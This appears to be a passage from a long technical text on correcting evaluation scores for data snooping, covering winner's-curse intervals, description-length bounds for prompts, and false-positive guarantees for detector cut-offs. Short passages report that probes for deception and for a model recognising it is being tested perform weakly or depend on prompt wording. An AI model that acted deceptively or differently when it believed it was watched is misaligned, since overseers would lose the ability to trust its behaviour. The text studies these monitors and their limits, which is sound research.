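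The university's main obstacle is that it has no separate pool of essays left, because it has already tried its prompts on all 200. If it had kept 100 back, SIREN would have let it test several finalist prompts on them, whereas a single run on untouched essays allows only one frozen prompt.

### Correcting the winner's score without a split

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) use all the data both to choose a configuration and to score it, then correct the winner's score. A configuration wins only if it scores higher than its rivals, so a winning score comes from the upper part of that configuration's possible scores. The correction accounts for the missing lower part.

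Let $A$ be the true accuracy of prompt C, $\sigma$ the standard error of its score, and $L$ the bar. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that a winning score exceeds some value $x$ is

$$\Pr(\text{score}>x \mid \text{score}>L)=\frac{1-\Phi\left((x-A)/\sigma\right)}{1-\Phi\left((L-A)/\sigma\right)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The evaluator sets $x$ to the score that C actually got and looks for the value of $A$ that makes this chance 50%. That value is the corrected estimate. It is median-unbiased, which means that it is as likely to be too high as too low. The 95% interval contains every $A$ for which the chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

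If the scores are independent, the bar is simply the runner-up's score. When the prompts share their tasks, and all scores have the same standard error and the same correlation $\rho$, the bar is lower:

$$L = x-\frac{\text{lead over the runner-up}}{1-\rho}.$$

When configurations are scored on the same tasks, chance produces smaller differences between their scores, so a small lead counts for more. At a correlation of 0.8, C's lead of one essay (0.5 points) puts the bar 2.5 points below C's score.

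The table gives the results for C's score of 57.5%, along with what would have happened if the lead had been three essays.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.5% | 50.6% to 64.4% | 14 |
| Conditional correction, lead of three essays | 57.4% | 49.5% to 64.4% | 15 |
| Conditional correction, lead of one essay | 55.4% | 38.8% to 64.1% | 25 |
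| Simultaneous interval for all 20 prompts | 57.5% | 48.2% to 66.8% | 19 |

The correction barely changes the interval when the lead is three essays, but it reduces the lower limit by 12 points when the lead is one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the conditional interval can become infinitely long as the lead approaches zero. The university would have done better to keep 100 essays untouched, which would have given an interval about 20 points wide.

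The simultaneous interval is the cautious alternative. It is wide enough that the intervals for all 20 prompts contain their true rates together 95% of the time, so it is valid for whichever prompt wins. It does not lower the estimate, and it is widened to account for all 20 prompts even when most of them had no chance of winning. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that the conditional correction can outperform a simultaneous one only if some of the candidates are truly worse than the value under test. The conditional correction may therefore help little when the 20 prompts are minor rewordings of the same prompt.

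Andrews and colleagues also developed a hybrid that avoids the extremely long intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes it in two steps. The evaluator first constructs simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then applies the conditional correction, assuming those intervals contain the true values. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the evaluator allots a small part of it to the first step. The final interval can't extend beyond the simultaneous one, so a near tie can no longer make it arbitrarily long.

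The hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee than the conditional one. For each prompt that might win, the conditional interval contains the true score 95% of the time when that prompt wins. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid does so 95% of the time only across all winners. That is enough for an evaluator who will publish whichever prompt scores highest, so the hybrid is the better default for a recorded list. If the university might prefer a cheaper prompt that came a close second, the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* is more useful because it also gives reasonably narrow intervals for near-winners.

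All these corrections assume that each score would be unbiased without selection. Bastani and colleagues note that this holds when someone chooses one option from a finite list and scores each by a plain average, as the university does. It fails when a predictive model supplies the scores, and a biased grader would violate the assumption in the same way.

The correction also has to match how the evaluator chose the configuration. The formula above applies if the university takes the top-scoring configuration, but not if it rejects that one for being too long and takes the next. Like the Reality Check, the formula doesn't suit an adaptive search.

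Finally, the list of prompts has to include the runner-up. Suppose the university had lost its records of H and M, and the next-best remaining prompt was three essays behind C. The corrected estimate would have been 57.4%, two points higher than with the complete record, and the interval would have been far too narrow.

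## Correcting when the number of attempts is unknown

An evaluator who has lost part of the search record can't apply the earlier corrections properly. An outside reader usually has no record at all, and can't tell from a score of 57.5% whether it came from three attempts or three hundred. Both can still estimate how many attempts it would take for luck to become a plausible explanation, or how much luck could have raised the score in any search of a given kind.

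### Lost, borrowed and adaptive attempts

The simplest problem is the evaluator's unrecorded attempts. A Reality Check leaves them out, so its p-value is too small. Sullivan and colleagues repeat a story from the business press about an investment manager who searched a United Nations CD-ROM and found that butter production in Bangladesh was the best single predictor of the S&P 500. A Reality Check that included only butter production would give the naive p-value.

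Other people's attempts cause the same error, even if an evaluator has recorded all of their own, because a prompt may have become popular by doing well on the same tasks that are in the test. White notes that accounting for other people's snooping requires their full performance data, unless all the teams agreed beforehand to share their maxima, as he suggests.

In an adaptive search, earlier scores influence later attempts, so even a complete record of the attempts isn't enough. Suppose the university only needs a pass or fail verdict on each of 200 essays, half of which should pass, and it tries 50 prompts that all guess at random. The best prompt will match the marker on about 58% of the essays. But the evaluator could also reverse the verdicts of every prompt that scored below 50%, then let all 50 vote on each essay. The prompts would then beat chance on these essays by about 2.8 points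 on average, and their majority vote would score about 65%, though it would score 50% on new essays.

The search record for this example lists 51 attempts: the 50 prompts and the vote. A Bonferroni correction for 51 attempts still gives a p-value below 0.001. The Reality Check also fails, because it keeps the same reversals in every resample.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) summarises how much worse adaptive search can be. With $N$ tasks and $t$ configurations fixed in advance, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln t/N}$. If each configuration can depend on earlier scores, the largest error can grow as $\sqrt{t/N}$. In the essay example, going from 50 prompts to 200 raises the best single score only from about 58% to 60%, but the vote's score from about 65% to 79%.

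### How many attempts would overturn the result

A reader who doesn't know the length of a search can ask how long it would have to be to explain the result. Take the earlier 7-point gain, with its standard error of 2.6 points and uncorrected p-value of 0.0036. If none of $K$ independent attempts truly beats the baseline, the chance that at least one does this well is

$$1-(1-0.0036)^K.$$

This is 4.9% for 14 attempts and 5.2% for 15, so the break-even count is about 14. Five wordings at three temperatures make 15 configurations, and a reader who thinks the evaluator made at least that many distinct attempts shouldn't treat the gain as established.

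A quicker method is to divide 0.05 by the p-value, which also gives 14. This is the Bonferroni correction in reverse. It holds however the configurations' results are correlated, so the result stays significant after a search of up to 14 configurations fixed in advance. After a longer search, it may or may not stay significant.

| Correlation between gains | Attempts before the 7-point gain stops being significant |
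|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.8 | about 150 |

The table assumes equal standard errors and normally distributed gains. The range is wide, and anyone defending the result can always claim that the attempts were highly correlated. Unless they can show this with recorded scores, the cautious figure of 14 is the one to use.

The count will also be wrong if the standard error is wrong. If the 300 essays came in families of five and the standard error was really 3.9 points, two independent attempts would be enough to overturn the result.

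For an adaptive search, the relevant count is the number of configurations the evaluator *could* have tried. Suppose the evaluator starts with one prompt and, after each score, chooses between two follow-ups depending on whether the result was good or bad. After ten rounds the record contains ten prompts, but the plan contained $1+2+4+\dots+512=1{,}023$. After a Bonferroni correction, the best gain would have to be 10.1 points to be significant, compared with 6.7 for ten prompts fixed in advance. Few evaluators plan their follow-ups like this. Someone who reads the failures and writes whatever seems helpful could have tried far more prompts, and the break-even count is of little use for judging that search.

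### Estimating the number of attempts

If some of the scores are still available, the evaluator can try to estimate the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would produce the same selection optimism as the correlated ones. Twenty equally good prompts whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 produce 0.84 standard errors of optimism. Three independent prompts produce 0.85, so the effective number is about three.

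The effective number of attempts that matches the optimism is useful for correcting a score but can be too small for correcting a p-value. With 12 gains and a correlation of 0.8, it is about 2.6. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0036 by 2.6 gives 0.009, half the correct value of 0.018, which requires an effective number of about five. The two effective numbers differ because the luck that all the gains share makes very large gains more likely but adds nothing to the optimism.

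Finance has the most developed methods of this kind. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a strategy's Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Their method compares the winning ratio with the best that luck would be expected to produce. For $N$ independent trials, a standard approximation to the expected maximum, in standard errors, is

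$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right),$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$, $e\approx2.718$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. $N$ doesn't have to be a whole number, so an effective number of attempts fits into the formula directly. For $N=20$ it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.87.

The same logic is stricter than a Bonferroni correction when applied to the essays. To pass at the 5% level, the gain has to exceed the expected maximum by 1.645 standard errors, and the 7-point gain stops passing after about four independent attempts. The rule is strict because it treats the best of several scores as varying as much as a single score, when it actually varies less.

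*Backtesting*, an article on evaluating trading strategies, states that the correction requires an assumption about $N$, the number of previous tests. It cites Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations for why some shares earn more than others. They also estimated how many tests had gone unpublished. If journals rarely print weak results, there will be fewer published results near the borderline than the stronger results would predict, and the size of the gap suggests how many are missing. They estimated that 71% of the factors tried were never published. Including these raised the Bonferroni hurdle only from 3.78 to 4.01 standard errors.

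The hurdle grows very slowly with the number of attempts. In the essay example, 14 attempts require a gain of 7.0 points, 140 require 8.8 and 1,400 require 10.3. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore shifts the hurdle by less than two points in this example, at least when the configurations were fixed in advance. A 12-point gain would clear it whether the search had 100 attempts or 1,000.

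The guess matters a great deal for borderline results, however, and experts in the same field can disagree about it. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, studied 156 portfolios based on published predictors and estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers their returns by only 12%. They argued that returns differed too much between predictors for noise to explain. They found that a hurdle of 1.8 standard errors was sufficient for predictors that had passed journal review, whereas Harvey, Liu and Zhu had recommended a minimum of about 3.2. Both hurdles are meant to limit the expected share of false claims among the published ones, which is a looser aim than controlling the familywise error rate.

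AI evaluators would find it even harder to estimate the missing attempts this way, because a typical evaluation report gives one winning configuration, while finance has hundreds of published results with comparable t-statistics. The effective number is most useful when the evaluator has a sample of the discarded scores and a rough idea of how many others there were.

### Testing against a reconstructed list

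An evaluator can avoid guessing the number of attempts by listing the configurations someone might have tried, running them all, and applying the Reality Check or Hansen's test to the whole set. Sullivan and colleagues did this with 7,846 trading rules.

They included only rules that had been in use for a substantial part of the period, and cited sources to show it. They left out rules that relied on subjective judgement and acknowledged that their list didn't include every rule investors had considered.

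The university could do the same with five prompt wordings, four numbers of worked examples, four temperatures and two ways of presenting the marking scheme, which makes 160 configurations. The p-value for a 7-point gain on 300 essays is about 0.15 if the configurations' gains have a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.05 if the correlation is 0.8. The university wouldn't have to assume either value, because the resamples would preserve the correlations in the data.

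Testing the whole grid also corrects for an adaptive search, as long as the search stayed inside the grid. Whatever path the evaluator took, the final configuration is one of the 160, and the test allows for the possibility that the best of them scored highest by luck. A reconstructed list is therefore more useful than an incomplete record. However, running 160 configurations on 300 essays takes 48,000 runs, which can be expensive, especially since some configurations may use costly agents.

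The evaluator also has to choose the grid without knowing which choice will make the result significant. A narrow grid understates the extent of the search, while a large one full of poor configurations can hide a real gain if the evaluator uses the Reality Check. Publishing p-values for two or three reasonable grids would let readers see how much the result depends on the grid.

The method fails when the search had no clear boundary. For example, nobody can list all the prompts a person might have written after reading 300 essays. White suggests, but doesn't prove, that a real effect should survive as the list of models keeps growing if the list's complexity is limited. Learning theory has a way to correct for the search without running the whole list.

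### A bound that doesn't need the count

An evaluator who wants a limit on how much luck can affect the score, one that holds for every configuration at once, starts by giving each configuration $a$ a nonnegative weight $w(a)$. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the evaluator must fix them before seeing the tasks.

Let $S(a)$ be the configuration's score on $n$ independent tasks and $A(a)$ its true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

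$$\Pr\left(S(a)-A(a)\ge\varepsilon\right)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The evaluator has a total error budget of 5% and gives each configuration the share $0.05\,w(a)$. Setting the right-hand side equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{w(a)}+\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The chance that at least one configuration exceeds its limit is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $0.05\sum_a w(a)\le0.05$. So with 95% confidence, every configuration stays within its limit, including the one the evaluator picks. The formula doesn't use the number of attempts, and the result holds whether or not the search was adaptive.

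For the grid of 160, equal weights of $1/160$ are the natural choice. On 1,000 tasks the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln160+\ln20}{2{,}000}}\approx0.064,$$

or 6.4 points. An evaluator who reports 70% can be confident that the true rate is at least 63.6%, even after choosing among these settings in the most opportunistic way possible.

Unequal weights help if the evaluator has a good idea of which configurations will work. Ten favourites could share half the total weight, and the other 150 configurations the rest. The limit would fall to 5.5 points for a favourite and rise to 6.6 for any of the others.

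A free-form prompt needs a different source of weights. If the evaluator can describe it in $k$ bits (yes-or-no choices) using a code fixed in advance, its weight is $2^{-k}$. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no complete description is the beginning of another. Each additional bit halves the weight and adds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to the numerator in the formula.

| What the winner could have been | Bits | Limit, 1,000 tasks | Limit, 10,000 tasks |
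|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration fixed in advance | 0 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Any of 160 settings | 7.3 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| A 120-bit prompt | 120 | 20.8 points | 6.6 points |
| A 3,000-bit prompt | 3,000 | over 100 points | 32.3 points |

The bound also holds for the vote on which the Bonferroni correction failed. Given the 50 random prompts, describing the vote takes 50 bits, because the evaluator chose whether to reverse each prompt. With 200 essays, the limit is about 31 points, well above the 15 points by which the vote's score was too high.

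This generality makes the bound wider. At a true rate near 50%, a Bonferroni correction with the usual normal approximation would allow 5.4 points for the 160 settings, while the bound allows 6.4. Both ignore the correlations between configurations. The bound is also twice as wide for a gain over a baseline, because the difference on a single task can range from −1 to 1. For comparisons within a fixed grid, a joint test with resampling is usually better.

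### Rip van Winkle's Razor

It is hard to decide how long a description really is. A phrase like "use the standard method" is short only because the reader already knows the method, which may have become standard by doing well on the same tasks.

Arora and Zhang address this by imagining an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created. The expert knows everything in the field up to that point and nothing after it. A result's description length is the number of bits this expert needs to reproduce it. Momentum, a technique for training neural networks, was well known before the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, so an instruction to use it can be brief. Batch normalization came later and may have caught on because it improved scores on such benchmarks, so the description has to spell it out.

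They applied this to two well-known image classifiers, using 50,000 ImageNet images. A classifier made an error if the correct label wasn't among its five guesses. The length of a classifier's description depended on how they counted bits in English text and on whether the expert already knew the methods of AlexNet, an influential network that may have been designed without the test data. The table shows the shortest and longest descriptions of each classifier.

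| Network | Measured error | Description | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

The limits are informative even though these networks have millions of parameters and thousands of teams had used the benchmark. The description only has to cover the training method, because random numbers and the training data determine the parameters. The low error rates also help, because Arora and Zhang use a version of the bound that accounts for the smaller variance of scores near 0% or 100%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 426-bit description would have given a limit of about 10%.

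The method's weakness is that nobody can consult the sleeping expert, so the researchers who wrote the descriptions also judged what the expert would understand. An evaluator who uses this method for prompts should err toward counting too many bits, and should spell out any prompting trick that became popular after the benchmark's release. At ten bits per word, the higher of the two rates that Arora and Zhang use for English, 120 bits is only 12 words. A 300-word page of instructions takes 3,000 bits, which is too many to give a useful limit with 1,000 tasks.

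### Using a language model to set the weights

A language model can supply the weights because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Natural phrases get much larger weights than strings of unrelated words. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used LLaMA-7B in this way when testing CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that describe the possible classes.

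Their bound is a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds apply to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over configurations, called the posterior. They penalise the posterior for differing from the prior, a distribution fixed in advance. When the posterior puts all its probability on a single prompt, the penalty is $\ln\left(1/P(\text{prompt})\right)$, where $P$ is the prior probability. The weighted bound above contains the same term, with slightly different constants around it.

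They imitated an overeager prompt engineer with a search that built each prompt one token at a time, keeping whichever token gave the best accuracy on the training images. For comparison, they calculated a limit using equal weights for all token sequences of the same length. With a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, each token then adds 15.6 bits. In the table, the ImageNet prompts are handwritten and the others come from the search.

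| Image set | Error on training images | Error on new images | Limit, equal weights | Limit, language-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The language model roughly halved the upper limits on error for CIFAR and OfficeHome. For ImageNet, the limit was about six points above the actual error, which is unusually close for this kind of theory. The search also couldn't memorise noise, since accuracy on the training images fell together with accuracy on new ones as the researchers randomly changed more of the labels.

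The results were much less reassuring on small datasets. With 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 prompts had an error of 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on new ones, so they had overfitted by nearly 12 points. The limit of 63.4% was correct but too loose to show how large the problem was.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that the earlier method gives useless limits with fewer than about 1,000 examples. To try to improve on this, they tell the language model what the prompt is for before computing the prompt's probability. A question about hate speech is much more probable after a sentence describing the task as hate speech detection than at the start of an arbitrary text.

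They tested this on online comments, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and at most a few hundred examples. A tuner that minimised the limit selected "Is this hate speech?", which took about 25 bits. Its test error was 11.2%, and the limit, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. A tuner that optimised only for accuracy produced a 30-word question that took 120 bits. This prompt had the lowest training error in the comparison, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its limit was above 100%. The result comes from one dataset, and the test errors are close together, but it suggests that preferring short, natural prompts can reduce overfitting even where the formal limit is too loose to be useful.

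Madras and colleagues also let the data influence the weights. Their theorem allows this if the evaluator sets the weights using only some of the examples and counts only the rest in the denominator, so the method partly amounts to splitting the data. Akinwande and colleagues mention the same objection to data-dependent bounds in general, that they use held-out data much as cross-validation does.

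All of these bounds assume that the model under test hasn't trained on the tasks. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify this for CLIP, whose training data isn't public. If a model has memorised the benchmark, even a two-word prompt can produce a score that won't carry over to new tasks. The training data of the language model that sets the weights also needs checking. If it included discussions of which prompts do well on the benchmark, the model will assign those prompts high probabilities, and the weights will no longer be independent of the tasks. To rule this out, the language model's training data would have to end before the benchmark appeared.

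### When only fresh tasks will do

For most evaluators, these bounds are a last resort. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tasks and uses 500 to choose a configuration and the other 500 to report its score. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 5.5 points for the one frozen configuration on the report tasks, regardless of prompt length. Using all 1,000 tasks for both choosing and scoring gives limits of 6.4 points for the 160 settings and 20.8 points for the 120-bit prompt. At the same confidence level, the split gives the tighter limit when the search covers more than 20 equally weighted configurations, although it leaves fewer tasks for choosing a good one.

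An evaluator needs fresh tasks when they can neither describe the winning setting briefly nor list the alternatives. This happens when an automatic tuner writes long instructions, or when a person adds a rule for each failure they read about. Fresh tasks are also necessary if the evaluator used the original tasks to adjust the model's weights, or pasted worked answers into the prompt. A break-even count can't replace fresh tasks in these cases, because a single edit can contain the answers to dozens of tasks.

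Borderline gains on well-known benchmarks also need to be confirmed on fresh tasks, because readers can't find out everything other teams tried. If the model may have seen the benchmark during training, fresh tasks are the only remedy, provided they aren't in the training data too.

The number of fresh essays required depends on the true gain. In the 7-point example, the difference between the two prompts has a standard deviation of about 45 points across essays. If the true gain is 7 points, 256 fresh essays give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If luck inflated the gain and the true gain is 4 points, the university needs 784 for the same chance. It should plan for the smaller gain because it has no record from which to estimate the effect of luck. The person who collects the new essays shouldn't know which kinds of essays the prompt tends to grade correctly.

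## Setting a threshold on one task set and reporting on another

Choosing a cut-off is a much narrower search than writing a prompt, so an evaluator can often limit the role of luck without collecting fresh tasks. Suppose the university also uses a model to look for essays that students didn't write themselves. It gives each essay a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a human reviews every essay that scores above the cut-off.

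### What a cut-off trades away

The false-positive rate is the share of honest essays that the detector flags. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of dishonest essays that it flags. Medical papers often report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve centered on 30 for honest essays and on 60 for dishonest ones, with a standard deviation of 15 in both cases.

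| Cut-off | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 45 | 16% | 84% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 65 | 1.0% | 37% |

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest essay scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Here the AUROC is 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

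Moving along the curve can raise the false-positive rate much more than the detection rate. In an example from *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy when a measure based on a blood test reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 raises the detection rate from 98% to 99.6% and the false-positive rate from 84% to 97%.

AUROC can hide poor performance at the cut-offs people would use, because it averages over the whole ROC curve. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on examples of deception unlike those in their training data. Their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected only 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive examples, compared with 1% for random flagging.

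A single pair of error rates can mislead too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two language-model judges at their default cut-offs compares arbitrary points on two different curves. The paper therefore asks every judge for a score on the same scale and uses one rule to turn all the scores into verdicts.

### A limit that covers every cut-off

Trying many cut-offs on the same essays is data snooping, but a mild form of it. Let $F(c)$ be the true share of honest essays that score $c$ or lower, and $F_n(c)$ the share in a sample of $n$ independent honest essays. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two over all cut-offs:

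$$\Pr\left(\max_c\left|F_n(c)-F(c)\right|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The false-positive rate at cut-off $c$ is $1-F(c)$, so the same limit applies to it. Setting the right-hand side to 5% with 1,000 essays gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2{,}000}}\approx0.043.$$

With 95% confidence, the measured false-positive rate is therefore within 4.3 points of the true one at every possible cut-off. This holds however many cut-offs the evaluator tries, even if earlier results guide later choices.

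The limit is this small because raising a cut-off can only remove flags, starting with the lowest scores. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to flag some of 1,000 essays, but a cut-off can produce at most 1,001 of them, and each differs from the next by only one essay if no scores are tied. Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 cut-offs would give a looser limit of 7.3 points, because it doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring cut-offs. For one cut-off fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.3 points in either direction, the same as the limit for all the cut-offs together.

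The limit for dishonest essays has to be calculated separately. For the limits on both rates to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can allow each a 2.5% chance of failing. With 1,000 essays of each kind, both limits are then 4.7 points. With only 100 dishonest essays, the limit on the detection rate grows to 14.8 points, and this is often the real constraint.

All of this assumes that the detector's scoring method is fixed. If the university rewrites the detector's prompt, the ranking of the essays changes, and the new prompt can flag sets of essays that no cut-off on the old score could have produced. With 20 prompts written in advance and a free choice of cut-off for each, the limit for 1,000 honest essays rises from 4.3 to 5.8 points. If someone wrote the prompt after reading these essays, that limit doesn't apply, and the university needs either fresh essays or the description-length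 bounds given earlier. A prompt that contained the honest essays themselves, like the earlier one with the pasted grades, could have a measured false-positive rate close to zero at almost any cut-off.

Reported scores often depend on choices that readers don't notice. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by comparing the model's activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then calculate the AUROC at each layer and report the one furthest from 0.5. In Noël's models, this step alone searched 24 to 36 layers. It also counted a probe that ranked examples backwards as a success, because an AUROC far below 0.5 qualified too.

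The wording of the prompts was also a free choice. Noël built 36 versions of the probe by combining six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, all with the same task text. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 for one version and −0.82 for another. A probe built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two kinds of test example differed in surface form. Correcting for the choice of cut-off could not have revealed either problem.

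### Guaranteeing a false-positive rate

The limit of 4.3 points is the same along the whole curve, so it is nearly useless for rare errors. With a measured rate of 1%, the true rate could be as high as 5.3%. Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, give a sharper method for a single target rate.

The university sets aside $n$ honest essays that played no part in building the detector, and ranks their scores from lowest to highest as $t_{(1)},\dots,t_{(n)}$. It will use one of these scores as the cut-off and flag anything above it. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and let $q$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all honest essays exceed. The cut-off $t_{(k)}$ is too low if it lies below $q$, and this happens only when at least $k$ of the $n$ essays score below $q$. Each essay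 does so with probability $1-\alpha$. The chance of ending up with too high a false-positive rate is therefore

$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

The university picks the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most $\delta$, the risk it will accept. A smaller $k$ means a lower cut-off, which detects more dishonest essays. The method works for any kind of detector and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the guarantee holds however few examples went into building the detector, although a poorly built one will miss more dishonest essays.

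The obvious way to get a 1% rate from 300 honest essays is to choose the cut-off that flags three of them. Then $k$ is 297 and $v(k)$ is 0.65. If the university repeated this with many samples of 300, about 65% of its cut-offs would have a true rate above 1%, and the average true rate would be 1.3%. The risk of a true rate above 1% falls to 42% if the cut-off flags two essays, 20% if it flags one, and 4.9% if it flags none.

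Even a cut-off at the highest honest score can't give the guarantee if the sample is too small. Its risk is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the university needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, this is 298.07, so the minimum is 299 honest essays. Looser settings need far fewer. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the algorithm in which $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both default to 10%, which requires only 22 benign examples.

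A small sample leads to fewer detections, because the cut-off needs a larger margin for chance variation. The table shows the method applied to the detector from the start of this section, with a limit of 1% and a risk of 5%. The last column gives the median over repeated samples.

| Honest essays | Flags allowed | Measured false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
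| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.67% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | 35% |

An evaluator who knew the true distribution of scores could detect 37%. Going from 300 to 1,000 honest essays closes nearly half the gap, and honest examples are usually easier to collect than dishonest ones.

Coarse scores can leave the detector unable to flag anything. If a judge grades suspicion from 0 to 10 and even one of 299 honest essays gets a 10, no essay can score above the highest honest score. A finer scale, or an average over several runs, makes this less likely.

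*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, is an example of careful practice with plenty of data. The researchers set their cut-offs on 80,000 human-written documents, separate from those used to choose among versions of the detector. They fitted a cut-off only if they expected it to produce at least 25 false positives in the calibration data. A count of 25 has a standard error of about 5, so at that minimum the false positive rate is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. At their main target false positive rate of 1%, they expected 800 false positives, so chance has little effect on the rate.

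### Several settings and several error limits

The university may want to choose among prompts as well as cut-offs, and to limit missed cases as well as false alarms. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it as a set of instructions for keeping a chosen error rate, or any other average loss, below a limit. The method turns the choice of settings into a multiple-testing problem:

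1. List the settings before looking at the calibration examples.
2. For each setting and each limit, calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit.
3. Keep the largest of a setting's p-values.
4. Approve the settings whose p-values pass a correction for the number of settings, such as Bonferroni.
5. Use any approved setting.

Say the university lists three prompts with ten cut-offs each. It wants to flag no more than 5% of honest essays and miss no more than 50% of dishonest ones, and it has 1,000 and 400 essays of the two kinds for calibration. With 30 settings, a p-value has to be below $0.05/30$, or 0.0017. Three of the settings might give these results:

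| Setting | Honest essays flagged | p-value | Dishonest essays missed | p-value | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 (2.8%) | 0.0004 | 160 (40%) | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| B | 36 (3.6%) | 0.021 | 130 (32.5%) | below 0.0001 | No |
| C | 20 (2.0%) | below 0.0001 | 180 (45%) | 0.026 | No |

All three settings are within both limits on these essays, but B and C could plausibly be there by luck. With 95% confidence, every setting the university approves is truly within both limits, so the university can choose among the approved settings by cost, convenience, or the calibration scores themselves.

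The second limit needs no extra correction, because an unacceptable setting breaks at least one limit and must pass the test for that limit to be approved. It would pass that test by luck at most 0.17% of the time.

Testing in a fixed order can avoid the Bonferroni correction. If there is one prompt and the only limit is on false positives, the university can start at the highest cut-off and work down, testing each at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. It can approve an unacceptable cut-off only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The university must choose the order without using the calibration data.

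The guarantee covers the limits but not the measured rates. If the university picks the approved setting with the highest measured detection rate, that choice biases the rate upward, so the published rate should be measured on a separate report set.

### How much tuned cut-offs exaggerate in medicine

Medical researchers often choose a test's cut-off and report its accuracy on the same patients. They commonly pick the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues simulated such studies to measure how much this inflates the reported accuracy, in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (2008). When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies with 40 people and about 86% in studies with 200. The shape of the score distribution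 made little difference.

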